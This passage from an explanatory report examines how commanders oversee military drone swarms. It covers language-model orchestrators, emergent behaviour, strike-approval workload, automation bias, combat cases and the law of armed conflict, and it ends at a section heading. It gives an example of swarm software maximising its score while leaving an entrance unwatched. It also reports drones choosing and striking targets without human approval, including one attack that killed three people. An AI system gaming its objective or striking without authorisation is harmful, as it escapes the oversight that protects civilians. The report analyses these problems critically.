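In other systems, people check the model's work. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal way of stating conditions about order and timing, such as "survey Y only after X". Operators can correct what the software recognised in the surroundings, how it split the mission into tasks, and which robots it assigned to each task. They approve the plan in stages but don't have to steer the robots.

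A language model can also keep working after launch. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, 2026) describes a system in which the user states an objective and the model carries it out by reading data from the drones and sending them commands. Iannoli tested six models on four simulated missions and concluded that they needed supporting software to turn an objective into dependable behaviour. A model in this role may influence all four decisions, including when to stop.

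*UAV-SwarmAgent* leaves the operator to decide how many drones to send. Its developers ran 255 simulated missions and derived a simple formula for how mission time depends on the number of drones, which an operator could use to make that decision.

### The Pentagon's contest

The software the Pentagon is seeking through its $100 million contest would take a commander's orders by voice, text or touch. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, the Pentagon wants any service member, not only specially trained pilots, to be able to give the orders. The general whom DIU quoted also insisted that a human always understand what the system is doing and why.

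The trade publication NextGen Defense reports that, besides translating the order, the software must combine data from across the fleet and coordinate the vehicles in real time. A language model could do all of this or only the translation. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two people familiar with the plans say that OpenAI's technology in the contest would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

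Scout AI, which sells similar software, describes a much wider role for its product. The company says its software assigns each vehicle a task, tracks the mission's progress and changes the plan as events unfold. When one drone finds the target vehicle, the software redirects the others and arranges what happens next while a person supervises. The company's own description shows how many functions the term "orchestrator" can cover.

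The contest was due to last six months, with five phases from software development to real-world tests, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The Pentagon said on 19 November that it had judged how well the software let operators assign tasks to different kinds of vehicles, manage them and understand what they were doing, Newsroom America reports. The results aren't out yet, so it isn't clear how much of this work the best entries leave to a person.

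Even a model that only translates orders may have to choose numbers to represent the commander's words. Suppose the commander in the survey example says that Y has become urgent. If the model records this as a priority of 10, both drones change course, but if it records 8, neither does. The commander could catch an unwanted result if the system showed the new assignments before sending them to the drones.

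## Can a commander predict what a swarm will do?

A preview of the assignments shows where each drone will go first, but not what the swarm will do ten minutes later. Setting an objective gives a commander control only if they can roughly foresee what the swarm will do. Someone who orders a survey of three buildings needs to know that the drones will stay away from the hospital next door and cover the entrances that matter, but doesn't need to know which drone will film which wall.

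### Group behaviour that no rule states

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that results from the drones' interactions and that no single rule describes. Suppose ten drones have orders to enter a warehouse, and a sensible safety rule makes each one hover whenever another drone is within five metres. If all ten reach the door together, they will hover outside until their batteries run low, even though nobody wrote a rule to block the door.

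A commander who knows every setting of a swarm may still predict the wrong behaviour, because the group's history can matter too. In the simulated animal groups described in the previous section, Couzin and colleagues found that the same settings could produce different patterns, depending on what the group had been doing before.

Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that robotic swarms modelled on natural ones inherit their unpredictability along with their adaptability. This argument applies best to swarms that coordinate through each drone's reactions to what is near it. By contrast, OFFSET's dispatcher used a fixed rule to choose five drones for a building, so the commander could easily predict which ones it would choose.

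Swarms in which AI models make the decisions may carry a further risk, because the models could influence one another in ways that testing each model alone would not reveal.

### Local and outdated information

Each drone acts on what it senses and what its neighbours report, which may differ from what the commander sees. Delays can change how a swarm behaves even when its rules stay the same.

Suppose a drone has been flying 8 metres to the right of its place in a formation, and each second it corrects half of the error it measures. With current readings, the error shrinks to 4 metres, then 2, then 1. With readings three seconds old, the drone keeps moving left after reaching its place. After five seconds it is 10 metres too far left, seven seconds later it is 12 metres too far right, and the swings keep growing.

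*Engineering sensorial delay to control phototaxis and emergent collective behaviors* (2015) reports a related effect in real robots that responded to the intensity of a signal around them. The experimenters could make the group gather or separate by changing only the delay in the robots' sensing. A designer can use a known delay this way, but jamming creates delays that the designer did not choose.

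Commanders also predict badly when they see only part of the swarm. In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016), people helped 25 simulated robots gather in one place with two walls in the way. Untrained people who could see the whole area gathered 90% of the robots within ten minutes. Those who saw only through one robot's sensors averaged between 45% and 59%, no better than a program issuing random commands. The controls were therefore good enough, and the main difficulty was knowing what the swarm was doing.

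### Orders that come too early

Fan-out calculations assume that a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. A swarm may instead do better if its commander leaves it alone for a while, because the group needs time to settle after each order. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the group had to stay together. Each robot misread every heading order by a random amount, and the robots corrected these errors by averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Each new heading order introduced new errors.

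Everyone did one session without delay and two in which orders and reports each took ten seconds to arrive. In one of the delayed sessions, the screen also showed the robots' predicted positions.

| Average per session | No delay | Delay | Delay with predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (higher means a better-connected swarm) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
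| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see the effect of an order before giving another, and the swarm held together better. But they found fewer targets, so the experiment does not show that waiting helped the mission. The predicted positions made up for most of the drop in targets found.

In *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) describes a case in which a new order took effect immediately, and the swarm split and only four robots reached the goal. When the order came later, all the robots reached it. In another example, robots had to change formation, and the best time for the order was after 20.6 seconds, while 10 seconds was too early.

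Waiting before sending an order can help. Suppose a group is flying towards a point 100 metres away and covers a tenth of the remaining distance each second, so it slows down as it approaches. The commander now wants it to stop after 60 metres instead. If the commander sends the order at once, the group slows down earlier and takes 33 seconds to get within 2 metres of the new stopping point. If the commander waits nine seconds, the group has covered 61 metres by then, because it was flying faster towards the more distant goal.

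The movement in this example is linear, so doubling the distance to the goal doubles the speed. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that neglect benevolence occurs in a class of linear systems and gives a way to calculate the best time for an order. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to come close to that time and that better displays can help them.

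Operators may also learn to wait through practice. In the experiment with 25 robots, three experts gathered between 76% and 99% of the robots while seeing through only one robot at a time. They waited an average of 43 seconds before giving their first command, while untrained people who never saw the whole area waited about six seconds. But the experts had helped develop the system and checked the sensors more often, so waiting was probably not the only reason for their success.

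Software could delay carrying out an order until the best moment without having any authority over goals. But a commander who has just seen civilians in the target area wants the swarm to obey a stop order immediately.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

How a person gives an order also affects how well they can predict its results. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, compared two methods of giving orders with 32 people, mostly students, who directed 50 to 200 simulated robots. In five-minute missions, the robots had to find objects that appeared at random and stay close enough to collect information from them before it decayed.

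Some people drew a box around robots on the screen and gave them one of seven behaviours, such as stopping, spreading out or moving to a point. Others placed virtual beacons that gave a behaviour to every robot within range. The experiment also included a simple program that moved robots at random until they sensed an object, then sent them to it.

| With 100 robots | Selecting robots | Placing beacons | Simple program |
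|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all maps | 779 | 627 | 847 |
| Average score, maps with obstacles | 719 | 590 | 695 |
| Orders per mission | 56 | 39 | None |
| Robots affected per order | 10 | 30 | None |

A beacon keeps acting on robots that enter its range later, so an order can affect robots the person never meant to include. People whose beacon orders affected more robots tended to score lower, while the number affected made no difference to the scores of people who selected robots instead.

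The gap between people's scores and the program's widened as swarms grew. On the two maps that Kolling and colleagues used for this comparison, scores tended to fall between 50 and 200 robots, by about 120 points for people selecting robots and 220 for people placing beacons. The program's score did not change significantly, so the larger swarms were no less capable but were harder for people to direct.

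*Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis, 2012), an earlier report on the experiment, suggested that beacons might work better for large swarms if people had more training. Participants had only 25 minutes of practice, so that remains possible. Beacons also have an advantage when communication is poor, because a person can place one without knowing where the robots are.

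### What the objective leaves out

A swarm can also surprise its commander by following an order exactly. Suppose three drones are watching a compound, and their software scores one point for each person they have not seen before. One drone over the courtyard would spot five new people a minute, a second would add three and a third would add two. A drone at the back entrance would spot only one. To get the highest score, all three drones would watch the courtyard and leave the back entrance unwatched.

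The software sends all three drones to the courtyard because that scores ten points a minute, while posting one at the entrance would score nine. This leaves the entrance unwatched. The commander also wants to know whether anyone slips out, but the score does not include that.

Better software would not solve this problem, because it would find the ten-point plan every time, whereas a less capable program might have left a drone at the entrance by chance. The commander could require one drone to stay there, which would lower the score by one point a minute, but somebody has to think of that requirement. A simulation before launch would show that no drone was at the entrance, if someone checked the entrance as well as the score.

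Sometimes the commander lacks a vital fact. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) simulated robots that search for the best site the way honeybees choose a nest. Traps surrounded the best site, and the simulated operator, who didn't know about them, tried to attract the robots there. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the operator used a weak beacon, which attracted only robots already exploring nearby. With a strong beacon, which also sent waiting robots out from their base, it lost at least 80%.

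In another simulation, the strong beacon also let the operator make the swarm choose any site, however bad. Obeying more closely makes a swarm more predictable, but it also makes a mistaken order do more harm. The weak beacon reduced the effect of a mistaken order but did not help the robots detect the traps.

### Meeting another swarm

A commander can test their own swarm before a mission, but usually can't test it against the enemy's actual software. Suppose two swarms, Red and Blue, both follow a defensive rule that sends two drones to meet each approaching enemy drone. One Red drone strays towards the Blue swarm, and Blue sends two drones. Red sends four to meet them, Blue sends eight, and Red sends 16. There are now 31 drones in a confrontation that neither commander ordered. In a test against an enemy that did not react, the same rule would have sent only two drones.

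Hälterlein notes a wider concern that unpredictable interactions between swarms could escalate a conflict. An enemy that worked out a swarm's rules could also exploit them. Kolling and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which a person divided a flock using "predators" like those in the previous section. An enemy drone could do the same to a swarm whose members avoid anything that flies at them.

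Commanders can limit the consequences without predicting the whole encounter. In the example, if each side could send no more than six drones without a person's approval, neither could commit most of its swarm automatically.

### What went wrong in the Golden Horde test

In December 2020, an F-16 dropped two bombs in the first flight test of Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme for weapons that work together. Verbruggen reported in *Drone swarms* (2021) that the mission failed because the bombs hit the wrong target. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in its detailed account, attributed the failure to a software fault, so the test is not an example of a swarm making an unpredictable choice.

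The bombs established radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software applied rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target, and identified the two highest-priority targets. However, because of an "improper weapon software load", the guidance commands never reached the navigation system. Without the new target locations, the bombs hit a fail-safe location.

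According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the bombs cooperated as intended, and the failure lay in the connection between two parts of the software. AFRL had an interest in defending its technology, but its explanation is specific and fits where the bombs landed. The test is therefore poor evidence that swarms make unpredictable decisions. It does show why a fail-safe matters, since the bombs fell on a location set for such a failure.

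The programme then flew larger groups. AFRL (2021) reported a successful test of four bombs in February 2021. In the final test that May, AFRL says, six bombs communicated with one another and with a ground station. Two struck one location at the same time, and two others made a synchronised attack on separate targets. Three flights with at most six bombs can show that the technology works, but not how often it would fail.

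### What tests and proofs can guarantee

Simulation allows far more trials. If a swarm completes 300 simulated missions without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a swarm with a 1% failure rate would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of doing so. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 missions without a failure. Either result applies only to conditions like those in the simulation, so the swarm could still fail when it meets an enemy tactic or type of building that nobody included.

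Formal verification can prove mathematically that a model of the software meets a stated requirement in every case, rather than only in a sample. One method checks every state the system could reach, but the number of states grows very quickly with each added drone. If each drone can be in 20 states, ten drones have 20¹⁰ possible combinations, or about ten trillion. Engineers therefore often simplify the model or prove properties of each drone separately.

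Some requirements are easier to prove than others. A proof that each drone will always stay inside a boundary also covers the whole swarm, whatever its size. Proving that the drones will stay ten metres apart is harder, because each drone's spacing depends on what its neighbours do. Proving that they will find every survivor is harder still, because that also depends on the terrain, the sensors and the survivors.

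A proof about how a swarm will behave applies only when its assumptions hold. Kolling and colleagues gave their participants a behaviour for spreading robots out that was guaranteed to bring them to an optimal arrangement in open space, but not when there were obstacles.

Engineers can use temporal logic to state some requirements precisely enough for a program to check. But neither temporal logic nor CommandSwarm's list of approved actions can reveal a requirement the commander forgot to state. A proof that software meets its requirements also covers only the version engineers analysed, so it does not help if technicians load the wrong one.

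### What playbooks gain and lose

Many of these surprises become less likely if a swarm can use only prepared behaviours. AFRL compares Golden Horde's "plays" to those of a quarterback in American football. Each play is an established group behaviour that the weapons can switch on or off when preset conditions are met. Verbruggen sees such playbooks as a way to keep some human control.

Engineers can rehearse each play and commanders can learn what it looks like, but plays can interact. If three groups of drones can each use any of ten plays, there are 1,000 possible combinations at any moment, and testing each play separately would not cover them. A short playbook with strict rules about which plays can run together is easier to test.

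A drawback of relying on preset plays is that the swarm may have no suitable response to something new. Golden Horde's bombs could follow their plays but would not find targets outside the criteria people had given them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a planner had listed only missile launchers and radars, the bombs would ignore ordinary buses, but they would also ignore a command post hidden in one.

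The foraging experiment gives a rough measure of this drawback. The simple program collected 68% of the available information on an open map but only 30% on a map with rooms and narrow corridors. When people selected robots, the share fell much less, from 49% to 35%. But another program, designed to spread robots around obstacles, collected 42% on the map with corridors. Prepared behaviour can therefore do better than a person improvising if its designers have anticipated the conditions.

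While the link works, a person can also supply information that the playbook lacks. In Golden Horde's final test, the ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight. A swarm that has lost its link can't receive such an update and has to choose among the plays that people loaded before launch.

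## Can a person still approve each strike?

The surprises described so far mostly concern how a swarm moves. Many of them matter less if the drones can't attack until a person approves. A commander will care much more about which vehicle a drone blows up than about which of ten drones flies down which street.

Movement decisions also far outnumber decisions to use force. If 100 drones each adjust their course once a second, they make 180,000 movement decisions in half an hour, but they might find only 20 targets. Nobody could make all those movement decisions, but one person could plausibly decide whether to strike each target.

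Norway's army has received a drone swarm whose operator decides what should happen while the software works out how to do it. In *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, published by Norway's defence research institute (FFI), someone working on the software gives the hypothetical example of asking a swarm to find every enemy target in a large area.

Software that decides where drones search also affects the use of force, because it influences which targets a person sees. If the drones search the north of a town first, the commander will spend the first half hour approving or rejecting targets there, and a more dangerous launcher in the south may never appear on the screen. Movement also affects how long the person has to decide. If a drone reaches its target with two minutes of battery left, the person must decide quickly. A commander can reduce both problems by setting the search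 order and a minimum battery reserve before launch.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a swarm proposes 20 strikes over 30 minutes, and a person takes 60 seconds to check each one. The checks take 20 minutes, or 67% of the person's time, which is just under the 70% limit on how busy an operator should be.

Now suppose the swarm proposes 100 strikes within five minutes. Checking them takes 100 minutes of work, so finishing in five minutes would take 20 people working without a pause, or 29 people who are each busy 70% of the time. The number of drones doesn't affect either calculation. If a swarm finds 20 targets in half an hour, approving the strikes takes the same amount of time whether the swarm has 20 drones or 500.

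The person has to check every strike the software proposes, which may be many more than the person approves. If the person rejects one proposal in three, approving 20 strikes takes 30 checks, which fill the whole half hour.

Proposals also tend to bunch. If they arrive at random, one every 90 seconds on average, queueing theory gives an average wait of about a minute before the person gets to each one. If all 20 arrive at once, the last one waits 19 minutes.

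Extra people can shorten the queue for approval, but not the time each check takes. If a target is visible for 20 seconds and a proper check takes 60, neither one person nor 29 could finish it in time, even with a single drone.

### Spreading the decisions out

Commanders can often choose when to make these decisions. If they know the positions of 100 fixed targets, one person checking one target per minute can check them all before launch in 100 minutes, or in about two hours and 23 minutes if that person spends only 70% of the time checking. The drones can then attack all the targets at the same moment. This works for a runway or a bridge, but it works badly for a truck, which may be carrying soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

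Another option is to stagger the attacks. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot. The targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Route-planning software saves the pilot from flying the whole route, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. If each connection takes three minutes, five strikes take 15 minutes, so the bombers have to arrive three minutes apart or wait.

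The Ukrainian cargo flights described earlier use the same arrangement without weapons. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence names the "Da Vinci Wolves" battalion as one of the first units to use the method systematically, but does not say how many drones one operator handles at once. That number matters because in the final minutes an operator can steer only one drone at a time by hand.

Drones can also wait near their targets. *Stronger together* (2026) describes Pasika, a system made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering. Its drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A Ukrainian National Guard operator says it has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast to stop with individual drones. Waiting nearby saves flight time, but the operator still has to identify the targets,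 and the article doesn't give the number of targets one operator handled in an assault.

Drones use up their batteries while they wait for approval. If 20 drones arrive together and each can circle for ten minutes, a person who needs 60 seconds to review each target can review only ten targets in that time.

### When nobody can reply

A person can't approve a strike without a link to the drone, but an unreliable link is less of a problem than none. If the link works for one minute in every ten, the person can study the drones' pictures during the gap and send decisions at the next contact. Some decisions will then be based on pictures taken ten minutes earlier, so each drone would have to confirm that it is still looking at the same vehicle and that nobody has walked up to it.

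If the operator expects to lose the link near the target, they can approve the strike just before that happens, using the kind of lock-on software described earlier. Janes reports that Auterion, an American drone-software company, says its version works without a radio link or satellite navigation. The operator has chosen the target but can't reverse that decision once the link is lost.

The Danish company Nordic Wing makes a drone called the Raptor. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a person always confirms the target, and the drone destroys itself in the air if it loses its radio link for a prolonged period. This protects people from an attack that nobody is supervising, but an enemy who can jam the link for long enough could destroy every Raptor within range.

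The clearest case in which nobody could approve a strike involved only one drone. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Staples (2026) writes in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that the drone's software had been trained to recognise propane tanks and selected those at the station as targets. The drone missed them, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so no operator could have approved the attack or called it off. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software.

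### Four ways to approve an attack

Besides using the approval and veto rules described earlier, a person can approve several targets together or decide in advance what kinds of target the drones may attack.

| Form of approval | What the person decides | What happens if the person is too busy to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | Whether to attack this vehicle | The drone does not attack |
| A batch | Whether to attack everything on a list | None of the drones attack |
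| A veto window | Whether to stop this attack | The drone attacks when time runs out |
| A class of targets | Which kinds of target the drones may attack, where and until when | The drone attacks anything that its software places in the class |

The choice between approval and veto matters most when the person is overloaded. Suppose 20 proposed attacks arrive together, each with a five-minute deadline, and the person needs 60 seconds to check each one. They can check only five in time. The other 15 don't happen if attacks need approval, but they all go ahead without anyone checking them if attacks proceed unless someone objects.

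The labels for these rules can be confusing. The Pentagon is running Swarm Forge, a competition for swarm software with 27 selected participants. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, quotes a defence official who describes the people in the competition's trials as neither fully in the decision loop nor fully out of it. The official said the drones can find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice. If the drones have to wait for that confirmation, the commander is approving each target, even though the official doesn't describe people in the trials as fully in the loop.

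#### Batches

InternetUA also describes a demonstration by Auterion at a farm in Maryland, which Bloomberg reported in August 2026. An operator launched five small quadcopters towards a working British tank from the Cold War. Using video from the lead drone, the operator selected five points on the tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another.

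Although five drones attacked, the operator had to judge only once whether the target was legitimate. The flight would have taken ten seconds at 20 metres per second, which left little time for the situation to change.

Auterion says that in an earlier test, one operator commanded three drones carrying live warheads to destroy three separate targets. InternetUA reports that the targets were inflatable tanks and that the test took place earlier in 2026 at a National Guard base in Florida. With real vehicles, each target would need its own check, even if a single command released all three drones.

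A longer target list is more likely to contain an error. If software identifies each target correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a list of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. Someone who can only accept or reject the whole list will often have to choose between a wrongful attack and no attack. Letting them remove individual targets is safer.

A batch can also change after someone has approved it. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, the Scout AI software described earlier submits its plan for approval before it starts but can change the plan afterwards. The original approval still makes sense if the new plan only sends a different drone to the same target, but it doesn't cover a target vehicle that the person has never seen. The software could therefore be allowed to change routes but required to get new approval before adding a target.

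#### Classes of target

The Swedish drone that Amir describes, which relied on a human-drawn map, chose its own target in a trial in January 2026. Scaleout, which developed the software, explains the method in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The drone detected vehicles with its camera, estimated their positions and ranked them using a weighted formula, whose criteria people can set before each mission. It then pursued the vehicle with the highest score and could switch if one with a higher score came into view.

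According to InternetUA's summary of Amir's article, the drone rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable target and dropped explosives on it. People had set the limits and started the exercise, and a standby pilot never had to step in.

The accounts disagree about important details. Scaleout names a different drone and lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as target types, but no engineering vehicle. It also describes a mission with no network connection, while the summary says the link stayed up throughout. If the link stayed up, a person could have approved the strike. The trial would then show that software can choose a target without human approval, but not that it was necessary for it to do so. Only one drone took part, so the trial didn't test how a swarm would divide targets.

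Approving a whole class of targets is risky when harmless objects greatly outnumber real targets. Suppose an area contains five missile launchers and 200 civilian trucks, and the software recognises every launcher but also misidentifies 2% of the trucks as launchers. It will label nine objects as launchers, four of which are civilian trucks. If a person has approved the whole class, the drones will attack all nine. Checking nine pictures would take a person nine minutes and could prevent the attacks on the four trucks.

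### Does a quick approval involve real judgement?

Those nine minutes help only if the person recognises the trucks. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on software, either by accepting its advice despite contrary evidence or by missing problems it doesn't flag. If the person recognises three of the four trucks, the drones attack only the fourth. If the person accepts every proposal, the drones attack all four, as they would have without the check.

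In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and gave advice. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate showed it was wrong. People without the computer did better on the monitoring part of the task. The experiment didn't involve weapons, but someone who approves strikes is in a similar position, because they have to catch a few errors among many good proposals.

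A case from the war in Gaza suggests how shallow a human check can become. In *"Lavender"* (2024), Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported on software that marked people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They knew that the software was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a human approved each target, but the check could not have caught most of the errors.

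Twenty seconds can be enough time to check a target. A commander who has watched a field for an hour may need only a moment to recognise a tank in it, while someone who sees the same blurred picture that the software analysed may do no better in two minutes than in twenty seconds. The person adds most when he or she has information that the software lacks, such as where a friendly patrol is or what the vehicle was doing ten minutes ago.

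There is also evidence that people reject bad proposals. In a Swarm Forge trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. InternetUA reports that some drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickup trucks outside the designated area, and that the commanders rejected these targets. A defence official thought the drones' software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota pickups in the desert.

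This is encouraging, but the official gave no figures for how many wrong proposals the drones made or how many the commanders accepted. People also tend to be more careful in a trial than after several nights of fighting. The trucks' location should also have ruled them out. If the software had checked each proposal against the area's boundary, nobody would have had to catch that mistake by eye.

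An armed force could measure how carefully operators check targets by planting false ones among the real ones during exercises. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If an operator approves 100 genuine targets in a row, the software may be good or the operator may have stopped looking. Approving nine out of ten planted ambulances as well would show that the operator had stopped looking.

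Automation could also improve human decisions. Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* argues that fatigue, numerous threats and poor communications leave pilots little time to think before they attack. Autonomous aircraft flying alongside them could deal with some of those threats, giving the pilots more time. This is a legal argument and not an experiment, but it is consistent with the numbers above, because a person who isn't steering 20 drones can pay more attention to each strike.

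### What has happened in combat

Swarmer, which makes software for coordinating drones, has the best-documented record of using swarms in combat. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The operator marks a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have found a target. One drone scouts and plots a route, while the others decide in what order to attack and when to drop their bombs.

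The operator therefore decides whether to attack, but the software controls the timing. If the bombs fall 20 seconds after the order, the operator's view of the target is probably still accurate, but if the drones wait ten minutes for a better angle, someone else may have entered the trench. Cherevko doesn't say how long the drones can wait or whether the operator can call them back.

A Ukrainian officer said that their unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight at once, and tests had involved up to 25. A mission needed three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of nine. This account is more credible than the company's figures because the officer uses the software and has no obvious reason to promote it.

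Those figures are much larger. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* mentions more than 10,000 missions, and Swarmer later claimed more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The company also sells other drone software, and neither total shows how many missions involved drones that coordinated with one another.

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's general staff, told Janes that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". He was talking about software that coordinates an attack without any operator involvement. Missions with Swarmer's software would not meet that standard, because an operator still gives the order to attack.

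Auterion's technology has been used in combat on drones that work alone. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with the technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds in which software helped to identify the target. Meier said that a human commander always checks a target chosen by AI before the drone may strike, although the technology can already work without this check. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they could not comment on the figures.

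Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test in which drones were allowed to select and kill targets without human oversight. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. The journal also reports that Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with the lock-on software that many Ukrainian drones carry, unless the ban covers only the choice of target.

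The swarms reliably reported in combat are small enough for one person to approve every strike. If each of eight drones had its own target, checking all the targets at 60 seconds each would take eight minutes. An operator might not have that long in a fast attack, or might lose the link before finishing, but a swarm of that size doesn't by itself force anyone to hand the decision to software.

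## What do law and military policy require of a swarm's commander?

A commander may have no legal duty to approve every strike, even when there is time to do so. The law of armed conflict, US policy and the rules under discussion in Geneva all concern how people decide to use force, and none requires a person to control every drone. The disputes are about how specific a person's decision must be and how long before the strike they may make it.

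### Duties that fall on people

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on those who plan or decide on attacks:

- Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering.
- Proportionality means calling off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
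- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify a target, and cancelling or suspending the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on people, not software, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Software can carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the software is good enough for it.

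The ICRC's paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has chosen, doesn't meet this definition. Much of what a swarm controller does, such as spacing the drones and planning their routes, therefore doesn't make the swarm an autonomous weapon.

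Suppose a commander orders a swarm to destroy a particular radar. The choice of drone matters legally only if it changes the likely effects, for example because one drone carries a bigger bomb than another. In that case, the commander can limit the size of the bomb without choosing the drone.

### One attack or several?

Suppose a swarm destroys five missile launchers over an hour. Four are in empty fields and the fifth is next to a clinic. If the whole operation counts as one attack, the commander might weigh the expected harm at the clinic against the value of destroying all five launchers. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander has to weigh that harm against the value of destroying the fifth launcher alone.

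Lawyers and governments disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts one attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, even if it strikes that target several times at once. By this rule, the swarm makes five attacks on the launchers, whereas ten drones that hit one launcher together make one.

The ICRC also holds that each of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can assess it. The commander must therefore make sure before launch that every strike the swarm might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This includes allowing for changes the commander could reasonably foresee.

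Tight limits on area and time make such an assessment much easier. Suppose that, on average, one civilian vehicle an hour appears in each square kilometre. A swarm active over one square kilometre for ten minutes would encounter about one vehicle every six missions, while a swarm active over 25 square kilometres for two hours would encounter about 50 in a single mission.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees that a commander can finish verifying targets before launch. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon will strike, so it continues until someone or something has identified that object. A commander can establish beforehand that a certain type of launcher is a lawful target, but not that the vehicle a drone finds 40 minutes later is a launcher of that type.

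People and software could share the work of verifying targets, so a person doesn't have to approve each one. But if part of the duty to verify remains after launch and the radio link fails, only the software can perform that part. A commander who doesn't trust the software to do so would have to restrict the swarm to targets that people have already verified.

### What US policy says

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version on 25 January 2023. Sari cites the new version in his 2026 paper. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that DARPA asked CODE's developers to support, but it doesn't set one level for all weapons.

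The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

Other rules depend on whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under the definition Sari quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Because the definition includes target groups, a swarm can be semi-autonomous even if no one assigns each drone a target. For example, if an operator selects a convoy of eight military trucks and software divides the trucks among 16 drones, the swarm is acting semi-autonomously. If the operator instead tells the swarm to destroy any military truck within ten kilometres, it is acting autonomously.

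Under a rule dating from the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses communications, it must not attack targets that an operator hadn't already selected. The swarm in the example could finish attacking the convoy but could not attack a radar that it discovered on the way.

US policy lets an autonomous weapon choose its own targets, but senior officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The policy therefore permits, but doesn't require, the armed forces to build a swarm that selects targets without a radio link, under this stricter review.

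### Meaningful human control of a group

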